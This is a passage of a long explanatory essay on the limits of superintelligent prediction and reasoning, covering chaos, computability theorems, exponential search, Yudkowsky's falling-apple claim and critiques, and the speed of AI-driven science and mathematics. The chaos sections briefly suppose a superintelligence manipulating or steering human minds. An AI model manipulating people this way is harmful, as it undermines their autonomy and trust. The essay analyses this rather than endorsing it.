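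*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) extended the test from six outcomes to hundreds of life outcomes, and prediction was poor there as well. This makes it less likely that the earlier result came from an unlucky choice of outcomes, but it does not show how much of the error is irreducible.

### Heninger and Johnson on chaos as a ceiling

Most discussions of superintelligence assume that the best possible performance is far above the best human performance. Heninger and Johnson (2023) question this assumption in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts. They consider a system that has unlimited thinking power but must still obey the laws of physics. Any limit on that system also applies to weaker ones.

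Heninger and Johnson point out that a task can have little headroom because it is very easy or very hard. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly. Other tasks are so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly, which Heninger and Johnson call a low ceiling. One example is predicting a chaotic system beyond its horizon. Every measurement has some error, and quantum physics prevents anyone from removing all of it, so the prediction fails after a time that greater intelligence can't extend much.

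Experiments show that single neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically. No one knows whether the brain as a whole magnifies atomic uncertainty into different thoughts and actions, but Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence might find it harder to manipulate people.

They grant that chaos leaves many things predictable. For simple chaotic systems, we can often predict how frequently each kind of behaviour will occur, and a superintelligence might find patterns that we have missed. Predicting frequencies fails when they change unpredictably, and nobody knows how often that happens in the systems people care about. So their argument is conclusive for some forecasts but speculative for human behaviour.

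#### Plans that work whatever happens

In a thread of the same name on the forum LessWrong, *superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader argued that people already live with chaotic weather, largely by preparing for whatever comes. An expert pinball player similarly keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it and away from the parts of the table where its path is hardest to predict. Another reader added that a sensible person would ask a superintelligence for plans, and that good plans would not depend on unpredictable facts.

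This reply is convincing wherever a robust plan exists. An architect doesn't need to know the date of the next storm to design a roof that will survive it. But a robust plan takes extra resources, because the roof has to be strong every day to survive the few days with storms. Some goals, such as winning a fair lottery with one ticket, have no robust plan.

The same point weakens the argument about manipulation. A chess grandmaster can be confident of beating a beginner without being able to predict the beginner's next move. One reader objected that people are easy to manipulate and that many ordinary people are already good at it. A manipulator only needs to know roughly how often different approaches work.

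#### Feedback in a chaotic system

Other readers pointed out that sensitivity to small disturbances also makes a chaotic system easy to steer, since a tiny push now can have a large effect later. Touchette and Lloyd calculated that if uncertainty grows by λ bits per step, a controller must obtain at least λ bits per step to keep the system in place.

Suppose the uncertainty about an object's position doubles every second, which is 1 bit per second, and a controller has to keep the object within a space 1 cm wide. Each second it must detect which half of that space the object is in and push accordingly, which takes 3,600 bits over an hour. Predicting the object's position an hour ahead to within 1 cm would take the same 3,600 bits at the start, as a measurement precise to one part in 2<sup>3,600</sup>. No instrument could provide that, but a cheap sensor can provide one bit per second. Engineers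 have used this kind of feedback in real chaotic systems, and *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies a similar analysis to reducing drag in a turbulent flow.

But the controller has to keep watching. If it stops, the uncertainty grows from 1 cm to 1 km in about 17 seconds. One reader noted that if a superintelligence had to steer a chaotic human mind this way, the person might escape its influence by going on a retreat in the countryside. Steering is also harder when other agents resist, since they can correct small disturbances or make their choices at random. The controller must also be able to measure and influence the system. One bit per second is enough to control a single quantity, but the atmosphere has an enormous number of them, and we have no way to measure and push them all.

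#### Headroom on other tasks

A reader in the thread also objected that Heninger and Johnson had merged two questions, whether a superintelligence would be omniscient and whether there is ample room for intelligence above the human level. He thought there was ample room but that omniscience was impossible. His example was an AI that could do whatever 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people could do working together at a hundred times human speed. Such an AI could not predict whether it would rain in Paris on a given afternoon next year, but it would do as much thinking in a day as about 125,000 times the world's present population.

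Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that many tasks undoubtedly have ample headroom. A ceiling on one task reduces the headroom on others only if they depend on it. Someone trading electricity for delivery next month would profit from a good long-range weather forecast but can't get one. That limit doesn't affect a mathematician looking for a proof, because the proof doesn't depend on the weather.

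## What no algorithm can work out, however much it observes

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything in the universe at one moment and all the forces at work. If it could analyse this information, he wrote, nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. Laplace thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from it.

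Pinker does not expect machines to come close to it either. In the exchange that Aaronson posted, Pinker predicted no "wonder algorithm", just "better and better gadgets". In his 2018 Popular Science article *We’re told to fear robots*, he contrasted the demon with a real-life knower, who has to learn about the world one subject at a time. He added that reading the whole internet would not make a machine omniscient, because the internet is finite and there is an infinite amount to know.

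There are things that no algorithm could work out, even with unlimited observations and computing time.

### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

Suppose a predictor receives a sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time, and has to guess each bit before it appears. The predictor is computable if it is a program that always eventually produces a guess. The sequence is computable if some program can write it out forever. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point.

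No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. To defeat any given predictor:

1. Run the predictor on the bits so far (at the start, there are none).
2. Write down the opposite of its guess as the next bit.
3. Go back to step 1.

These steps are themselves a program, so the sequence is computable, and the predictor gets every bit wrong.

For example, take a predictor that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie.

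| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |

The sequence 101010... defeats this predictor every time, although a child could continue it.

We can repair the predictor by having it continue 101010... as long as the bits match that pattern, and otherwise guess as before. If we count only what each predictor eventually learns, the new one dominates the old one, because it learns all the same sequences and one more. But the same three steps now produce 01101010..., which the new predictor always gets wrong. We could repair it again, but the result would have the same problem. Every computable predictor can be improved this way, so none is the best.

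The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to build a formal logic of learning from experience. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents it as a conflict between two reasonable demands on a universal method, that it detect every computable pattern and that it be computable itself. Giving probabilities instead of definite guesses does not help, because the next bit can always be one that the predictor gave a probability of one half or less.

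For every computable sequence, there is a predictor that gets every bit right, since it can contain the program that writes the sequence. The argument rules out only a single computable predictor that learns all such sequences.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that does learn every computable sequence. It takes every program that could have produced the bits so far and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, as Hutter's ideal agent AIXI does. The probability of each possible next bit is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs that output that bit next.

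The method learns quickly. Suppose a 20-bit program writes the sequence. That program starts with a weight of 1/2<sup>20</sup>, about one in a million, and always fits the data, so the probability that the method assigns to all the bits so far can never fall below 1/2<sup>20</sup>. Each time the method gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, that total probability at least halves, so this can happen at most 20 times, however long the sequence continues.

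Solomonoff's method escapes Putnam's argument only because no computer can carry it out. If one could, we could reverse its guesses to produce a computable sequence that it always predicted wrongly. Like AIXI, the method can't be computed because there is no general way to identify every program that will run for ever without producing more bits. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), a computer can approach the right values from below, but we can't tell how close it has come.

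The *Treatise* also argues that computable processes include essentially any natural environment we can conceive of. Sterkenburg is more cautious, because it is hard to see how anyone could check that nature never produces an uncomputable sequence.

The weights also depend on the programming language, as they do in Legg and Hutter's formula. In one language, the shortest program that fits a row of ten 0s may print 0s for ever, while in another it may switch to 1s after the tenth. Defenders of Solomonoff's method reply that the predictions from different languages converge as data accumulate, and that computers can approximate the method. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) shows that these replies conflict. Predictions converge under the ideal method, which nobody can use, but people who use different computable approximations may never come to agree.

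### Why powerful predictors are complex

The ideal method is uncomputable, and Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no short, elegant program comes close to it.

The proof uses the three steps above. The program that defeats a predictor consists of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each guess. Suppose the instruction takes 100 bits. A predictor whose shortest program is 10,000 bits long must then fail on some sequence that a 10,100-bit program can generate. So a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must itself have a complexity of at least about 999,900 bits.

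A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however complicated its beginning. Legg's theorem concerns predictors that have to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity.

Such predictors exist for every level of complexity. To learn all sequences with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits, a predictor needs only about 1,021 bits plus a fixed amount. Most of these bits record how many programs of up to 1,000 bits will produce output forever. The predictor runs all the programs side by side until that many have written enough bits, and ignores the rest. But no general method can calculate this number. Legg also proved that, above some level of complexity, no fixed set of axioms can prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to that level. He put the level at around 1,000 bits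 for reasonable choices of axioms and language. He expected that researchers would have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment.

Only sequences that are extraordinarily slow to compute require a complex predictor, according to a result in Legg's paper. If a program can write the *n*th bit of a sequence in fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, at least from some point on, then one fixed and fairly simple predictor will learn the sequence. After *n* bits, this predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> steps each, then predicts the next bit using the first program on a fixed list whose output matches the data. This suggests that the world is not full of patterns that only an immensely complex mind could learn.

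This simple predictor would be useless in practice, because after 100 bits it would need about 6 × 10<sup>60</sup> steps to make its next guess. A computer that had performed a billion billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 4 × 10<sup>35</sup>. So a method exists for learning sequences that a computer can produce at an ordinary speed, but the search takes too many steps.

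### Questions that defeat perfect knowledge

Laplace's demon has an advantage over these predictors because it already knows the laws and the exact state of everything. But even with that knowledge, an algorithm couldn't answer some questions about the future.

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing asked whether any procedure could examine a program and determine whether it would ever stop, a question now called the halting problem. If we had such a procedure, we could use it to write a contrary program that runs for ever if the program it examines would stop, and stops if that program would run for ever. Given a copy of itself to examine, the contrary program would stop if and only if it ran for ever. This is impossible, so there is no such procedure.

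Such a procedure would have been very powerful. For example, we can write a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. If we knew whether the program ever stops, we would know whether Goldbach's conjecture, unresolved since 1742, is false.

The halting problem also appears in idealised physics. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes a theoretical pinball machine that Cris Moore designed in 1990. The ball's starting position is a number with endless decimals, which encode the data for a computation. The bumpers carry out the program, and the ball leaves the machine if the program stops. A general method for telling whether the ball will ever come out would therefore solve the halting problem. This limit on prediction remains even if forecasters know the starting position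 exactly, unlike the limit from chaos, which comes from imperfect measurements.

Others have since found the same problem in more realistic theories. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can always determine from a complete description of a material's particles whether exciting the material from its lowest energy state takes a minimum amount of energy. In 2021 Eva Miranda and colleagues described an ideal fluid in which no algorithm can always determine whether a floating object will reach a certain region.

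These results rule out only a single method that works for every case, and physicists can still calculate the answer for many particular materials. The results also depend on something infinite, such as an endless grid of particles or a position with infinitely many decimals. A real object has a finite number of parts, so the demon could in principle list all their possible arrangements. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute, who studies the limits of knowledge, told Quanta Magazine that the results were profound but had no implications for humans. Moore doesn't think the fact that life is finite is a reason to dismiss infinite problems, and other physicists point out that physics needs infinite theories to describe real things. Climate models, for instance, treat the ocean as a continuous fluid because nobody can track every molecule.

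People sometimes draw overly strong conclusions from the halting problem. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used it to argue that we could not, in general, guarantee control over a superintelligent machine. Fox (2024) replies in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the standard theorem they relied on does not apply to every trait of a machine, so a general test may be possible for the traits it does not cover.

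### Predictions that change what they predict

A real predictor is also part of the world it predicts, so its predictions can change what happens. Suppose we connect a lamp to a computer so that the lamp goes off whenever the computer displays the prediction "on", and goes on whenever it displays "off". The displayed prediction will always be wrong, even if the computer has an exact model of how the lamp works. The computer could still work out what the lamp will do and show the right answer on a second screen that isn't connected to the lamp, so the setup only limits what it can display on the first screen.

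A prediction can affect the outcome and still come true. Suppose 900 drivers would use a road if they expected it to be empty, and one of them stays at home for every two cars in the traffic forecast. If the forecast is *f* cars, the actual number will be 900 − *f*/2, so a forecast of 600 will come true. No correct prediction exists for the lamp, because each of the two possible predictions produces the opposite result.

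Keeping predictions secret does not remove the problem entirely. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007) and *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert defines an inference device as anything that observes, predicts, remembers or controls part of the universe that contains it. Someone sets the device up with a question, and it ends in a state that means yes or no.

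In a deterministic universe, the device could be Laplace himself. At nine o'clock we ask him whether the universe at noon will be in a state that does not follow from his thinking "yes" at eleven. If he thinks "yes" at eleven, the state at noon does follow from that, so he is wrong. If he thinks "no", it does not, so he is wrong again. This is true even if he tells no one his answer, because his thought is itself a fact about the universe. Any device has at least one question of this kind that it cannot answer correctly.

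Adding a second demon to answer the questions that the first cannot answer does not help, because the two demons and whoever chooses between them form a single larger device, and there is a new question that this device cannot answer.

Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot both be guaranteed to predict each other correctly if we can set up each one independently of the other. Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes", and ask Alice whether Bob is not thinking "yes". If Bob thinks "yes", he is right only if Alice thinks "yes" too, but then she is wrong. If Bob thinks "no", he is right only if Alice also thinks "no", but then she is wrong again. So at most one device in a group of independent devices can be guaranteed to predict all the others.

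The proofs show that no being inside the universe can answer every question about it. They apply even in a finite universe and to devices that can compute things no ordinary computer can, and they don't depend on chaos, quantum physics or the speed of light. But they rule out very little else. The question such a being can't answer correctly is about its own answer, and it might still be right about every storm and every disease. Wolpert wrote that his results show Laplace to be wrong "in a limited sense". The result about two devices may matter more in practice, since rivals often want to predict each other.

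### When each added variable doubles the work

Many problems have an answer that an algorithm could find, but only after an impossibly long search. Suppose a plan involves *n* yes-or-no choices, and the only way to find the best plan is to try every combination. Each added choice doubles the number of combinations, so there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> to try.

| Yes-or-no choices | Time at a billion combinations per second | Time on a machine a thousand times faster |
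|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 second | a thousandth of a second |
| 40 | 18 minutes | 1 second |
| 60 | 37 years | 13 days |
| 70 | 37,000 years | 37 years |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 40 billion years |

If each added choice doubles the work, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. A machine a million times faster could handle about twenty more. If the work grew only with the square of the number of choices, a thousandfold speed-up would allow about 32 times as many.

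Pinker used this point against Aaronson's proposal of an Einstein sped up a thousandfold. He argued that the number of possible scientific theories must grow exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold speed-up would be "a rounding error" in the time needed to find the true one. Progress depends on searching the tiny fraction of theories that are likely to be true. Aaronson answered that a simulated Einstein would already be as good as the original at finding such shortcuts, and the speed-up would add to that ability. Both points are correct, because extra speed barely helps a blind search but lets someone who is good at finding shortcuts get more done.

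#### Hard cases and typical cases

Sometimes a shortcut avoids the exponential search. Suppose we must seat 100 wedding guests at two tables, and some pairs of guests refuse to share a table. There are 2<sup>100</sup> seating plans, but we don't need to check them all. Once we put one guest at the first table, that guest's enemies have to go to the second, their enemies to the first, and so on. We either finish quickly or find two enemies at the same table, which proves that no plan will work.

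This reasoning fails with three tables, because an enemy of someone at the first table could go to either of the other two. Computer scientists know of no method that is fast for every guest list, and most doubt that one exists. If they are right, no superintelligence will find one.

But this concerns the worst cases. If only a few guests have quarrelled, almost any sensible method finds a seating plan quickly, and if nearly all have, it soon becomes clear that no plan exists. The hardest lists are usually in between. Heuristics, which usually work but come with no guarantee, can therefore succeed on most lists we are likely to meet. An approximate answer, such as a plan that leaves only one pair of enemies together, may also be good enough.

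Finding the shortest route through a set of points is another problem for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. But in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no other was shorter. They did this by ruling out huge groups of routes at once.

Typical cases may be hard too. People who design encryption look for problems in which almost every case is hard. A common type of key has 128 bits, and a machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all. A more intelligent attacker might discover a flaw in the method or trick someone into revealing the key, but could not succeed just by guessing faster.

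### What the theorems imply about the human level

All these limits apply to people as well as machines, because the human brain is also a physical system. Fox argues that no machine, however intelligent, will ever break the laws of physics or compute something that a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) cannot. The second limit follows from the first if, as current physics suggests, a Turing machine can simulate every physical process.

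Some philosophers think that human minds are an exception. In 1961 J. R. Lucas argued that, for any consistent machine that proves mathematical statements, a person can see the truth of a statement that the machine cannot prove. The usual reply is that the person can see this only by knowing that the machine is consistent, and it may be impossible to know that about a sufficiently complicated machine. Even if Lucas were right, people would have an advantage in one kind of mathematics, but that would not let them predict everything.

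Pinker is therefore right that there can be no algorithm for everything. The diagonal argument proves that nobody can reach the top of the scale, but it applies equally to a predictor that can only count 0s and 1s and to one that knows all of present-day science. Since the proof doesn't refer to the human level, it doesn't show how far below the top we are, or whether there could be another mind in between.

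A limit that nobody can reach may still leave room for large differences in ability below it. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10<sup>120</sup> possible chess games. Neither people nor programs could ever examine them all, yet programs play far better than people.

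## How far reasoning can replace experiment

A system that cannot know everything might still need far fewer observations than people do. Yudkowsky made a bold claim of this kind in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would already be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame. He added that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it could also see a bent blade of grass.

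The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern that encodes a picture of 4,194,304 bits. The picture takes about a month and a half to arrive, and the next one comes ten years later. Physicists come to suspect the pictures show objects in a space of five dimensions. They have to correct their laws of motion after the third picture, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. The senders turn out to be rather unintelligent aliens, and the humans eventually outwit them.

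Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He accepted that a given amount of data limits what anyone can infer from it, but thought this limit was far above anything people achieve.

Even in the story, though, reasoning can't fully replace observation. After the first picture, two theories survive years of study by the best minds on Earth, and the first 128 bits of the second picture are enough to discredit one of them. Later the humans read the aliens' physics papers and learn far more from the results than the aliens did, but they still depend on experiments the aliens ran.

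### The bits in a falling apple

Picking one hypothesis out of *N* equally likely ones takes log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits of relevant evidence, because each bit rules out, on average, at most half of the remaining probability. That is 10 bits for 1,024 hypotheses and about 20 for a million.

By this count, the claim about the apple is not absurd. Suppose someone could write down general relativity in one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. Then 8,000 bits of evidence could single it out from everything else of that length. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, has about 7.4 million bits, so three frames would have more than 2,700 times the bits needed.

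But few of these bits are relevant. The number of bits by which an observation favours theory A over theory B is

log<sub>2</sub> [P(observation | A) ÷ P(observation | B)]

If both theories give the observation the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0, however many pixels the picture has.

Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity make almost the same prediction for a falling apple. Near the Earth's surface they differ by a fraction of roughly *GM*/*Rc*<sup>2</sup>, or about 7 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *R* are the Earth's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. Over a fall of one metre, the difference is roughly a billionth of a metre. In an image where each pixel covers a millimetre, that is about a millionth of a pixel's width.

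Averaging many measurements can reveal shifts smaller than a pixel, but shifts this small are hard to detect this way. If each measurement has a random error of σ and the theories' predictions differ by δ, each measurement supplies on average δ<sup>2</sup>/(2σ<sup>2</sup> ln 2) bits of evidence. With an error of a millimetre and a difference of a billionth of a metre, that is about 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> bits, so one bit would take more than a trillion measurements. At 30 frames a second, with a thousand independent measurements of the apple's position in each frame, a camera would have to film falling apples continuously for about a year and a half to collect that many.

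Other effects would still mask the relativistic correction. Air resistance holds an apple back by a few millimetres in the first metre, which is millions of times more than the correction. The observer also doesn't know the exact strength of gravity in advance, and a very slightly stronger pull would look much the same as the correction. The observer couldn't even infer Newton's rule that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because over one metre it shifts the apple by only about 50 billionths of a metre compared with a constant pull.

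### titotal's investigation and the replies

In 2023 titotal, a pseudonymous writer with a doctorate in computational physics, examined the claim in detail and concluded that it was wrong or at least misleading. The writer took the claim to mean that a superintelligence would consider Newton's theory highly probable after three frames, and would give general relativity a decent probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass.

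Newton's theory says that all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side do not visibly move together. For apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, titotal put the force between them at about 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> newtons and gave the same figure for the acceleration, apparently forgetting to divide by the mass. The acceleration should be about 2.7 × 10<sup>−11</sup> metres per second squared, which would move each apple just over a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. The conclusion still holds, because a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about seven billion times as much force.

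Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798. He needed balls of about 160 kg, a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts. titotal argues that an experiment has to isolate one variable, and that this is very unlikely to happen by accident in front of a webcam.

The frames also fit many other theories. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To reach Newton's explanation, the observer has to suppose there is an unseen object about 10<sup>25</sup> times as massive as anything in the picture. titotal had also tricked readers by using example images of an apple and some grass that came from computer animations, and neither program contained Newton's law of gravity or Einstein's.

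One reader replied that Newton's law and general relativity predict the same fall, so the frames can't distinguish between them and we can only choose the simpler theory. Newton's law looks simpler to us, the reader argued, but a mind that had spent lifetimes on curved geometry might find Einstein's equations just as natural. titotal answered that general relativity might be the simplest theory for someone who already knew what Einstein knew about light, but not for someone who had only three frames.

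Another reader guessed that all of fundamental physics would fit into less than a kilobyte, much less than an image contains. The reply was that a full hypothesis must also explain how those laws lead to a planet, an apple and a camera, which takes many more bits than the laws. Others thought the light in the picture would be more useful than the apple's fall, because its spectrum contains clues to quantum physics. But a webcam records only the amounts of red, green and blue at each point, and nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from three numbers.

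The spaceship example supports Yudkowsky's claim more than titotal allows. Einstein began from the idea that dropped objects move the same way in an accelerating spaceship as in a gravitational field, so a superintelligence that knew the right mathematics might well put general relativity on its list. Yudkowsky's claim, as worded, requires little more, since he allowed that Newton's theory might rank higher. But the frames could not move general relativity up the list. If its shortest description were 20 bits longer than that of Newton's theory, it would start about a million times less likely, and the frames would not change that ratio. Many false theories of similar length would be in the same position. An engineer who sets the clocks on navigation satellites needs to know which theory is true, because relativity affects those clocks.

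### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson's sped-up Einstein has an easier task than the mind with the webcam, because he starts with everything physicists knew in 1904. Pinker objected that a faster search would hardly help with an exponential number of possible theories. He also objected that particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials would still have to run, "with data accumulating at a rate set by the world". He concluded that speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science by as much.

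Aaronson had already conceded much of this, saying that his Einstein could propose experiments to human physicists but would have to wait what felt like an extremely long time for the results. He added that an AI would at least not grow old while it waited. His direct reply to Pinker was mainly about the search for theories. He thought it radical, not a reasonable default, to say that Einstein at his peak, given a thousand years and all of modern knowledge, would achieve little more than he did in life.

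A commenter, Mateus Araújo, suggested that physicists already had the theoretical basis for special relativity by 1862. If so, a superintelligence might have found it 43 years before Einstein, and general relativity 53 years before him. Physicists also had a relevant observation from 1859, when the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning about a hundredth of a degree per century faster than Newton's theory predicted.

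Le Verrier suspected that an undiscovered planet caused the anomaly in Mercury's orbit that general relativity later explained. This was sensible, since he had correctly predicted Neptune in much the same way. No amount of thinking could have ruled out the extra planet, so astronomers had to look for it. Einstein's theory also predicts that the Sun bends starlight by about a two-thousandth of a degree, and astronomers needed a solar eclipse to check. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, and the eclipse that made him famous came in May 1919. If he had thought a thousand times faster, he would still have had to wait those three and a half years, which would have felt like 3,500.

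The computer scientist Ernest Davis, also commenting on Aaronson's post, questioned how much speed has to do with genius. He imagined a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. Making this scientist think a thousand times faster would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers. Davis agreed that a faster Einstein might have written the papers of 1905 in a day, but doubted we could be confident about how much more would have followed.

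### When waiting limits the speed

A formula from computer engineering, known as Amdahl's law, shows how much the waiting matters. If a share *w* of research time goes on waiting for experiments and the rest on thinking, and the thinking becomes *s* times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

Suppose a ten-year project consists of eight years of thinking and two of waiting. A thinker a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in about three days but would still have to wait two years, so the whole project would go only about five times faster.

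| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0% | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |

If 20 per cent of a ten-year project is spent waiting, most of the benefit of faster reasoning comes from the first tenfold increase in speed. The first doubling saves four years, the second saves two, and the tenth saves about three days.

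The formula assumes that a faster thinker needs the same experiments as before, but a better thinker might need fewer. Suppose one of 1,024 samples contains a contaminant, and each test takes a week. Testing the samples one at a time would take about ten years on average. If the test also works on mixtures, a researcher can test half of the samples mixed together to learn which half contains the contaminant, then keep halving that group, which takes ten weeks in total. A laboratory with enough equipment could test every sample separately in a single week. If improvements like these cut the waiting in the earlier ten-year project to a tenth, the overall speed-up would rise from 5 to about 48.

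Simulation can replace some experiments. Engineers can crash a simulated car because they already know how steel bends. But a simulation only works out the consequences of what its designers put into it, so a simulated patient can't reveal a side effect that depends on an unknown biological process.

A fast reader could also find answers in existing data and papers. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, said "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The search was still useful because it found solutions that the specialist who kept the list had missed.

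The formula could also overestimate how much time faster thinking would save. Scientists do some of their thinking while they wait for experiments, so speeding up that thinking would save no time. A faster thinker might also come up with many more ideas that need testing, which would lengthen the queue for the laboratory.

### Amodei on the marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay, suggested borrowing a concept from economics. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic. Economists ask how much more a business would produce with one more worker or machine, which they call the marginal return to labour or capital. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposed that we ask the same about intelligence, and he listed five things that could limit its returns:

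- The physical world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too chaotic or complex to predict much better than we do now.
- People, laws and customs restrict what anyone can do.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

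Amodei imagined millions of copies of an AI that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and worked 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejected both the idea that such a system would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. He argued that over time it could get around some of the limits it faced. It might design a bigger particle accelerator, or a way to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn only from live animals.

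For biology, he guessed that AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He thought roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, might drive more than half of progress in the field. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggested to him that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

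This evidence is suggestive but has other explanations. Researchers who have made one major discovery find it easier to get money, equipment and talented students, so repeated success is not due to skill alone. CRISPR seems obvious only to people who know it worked. A scientist in 1990 would have had to choose it from thousands of curiosities, and would have needed experiments to find out which were useful.

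Amodei himself was very sceptical that AI could make 100 years of progress in a single year. Experiments take time, and researchers have to repeat and revise them to learn what they cannot deduce. The table shows how many rounds of experiments fit into ten years if each round depends on the one before. The times are only examples.

| Experiment on | Time for one round | Rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|
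| Cells | 2 weeks | about 260 |
| Animals | 6 months | 20 |
| People | 5 years | 2 |

Thinking faster does not add rounds of experiment, so a more intelligent system would have to learn more from each one. One way is to find treatments whose effects are easier to see. Amodei noted that clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the size of the effect, so a drug with an effect ten times as large needs about a hundredth as many. Drugs against ageing are harder to test because their full effects take decades to appear. Amodei hoped researchers could measure reliable early signs of ageing instead, but they would first have to show that those signs predict how long people live.

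### Mathematics, where nobody has to wait for data

If waiting for observations is what slows down a fast thinker, AI should advance furthest in fields that need no new observations. Mathematics is the clearest example. Mathematicians' experiments, such as checking a conjecture on many numbers, are calculations that a computer can do at its own speed.

AI has improved very quickly in mathematics. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems with answers that a computer can check, and its hardest level, Tier 4, is research-level. In September 2026 the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4, up from a best score of about 5 per cent when the level was new in July 2025, and had then solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved.

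The two scores come from different versions of the test. The first version had 50 problems. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI replaced it with a corrected set of 43. But the corrections cannot explain most of the improvement. Even if half of the original problems had been impossible to get right, a model that could solve the rest would have scored 50 per cent, and the earlier score was 5 per cent.

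FrontierMath problems have known answers, but OpenAI has also tested its models on unsolved problems. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. On 6 October, the company released 722 manuscripts, largely written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claims about several famous problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question in theoretical computer science. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

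Some of the results are probably wrong. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Even when a proof passes the check, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters.

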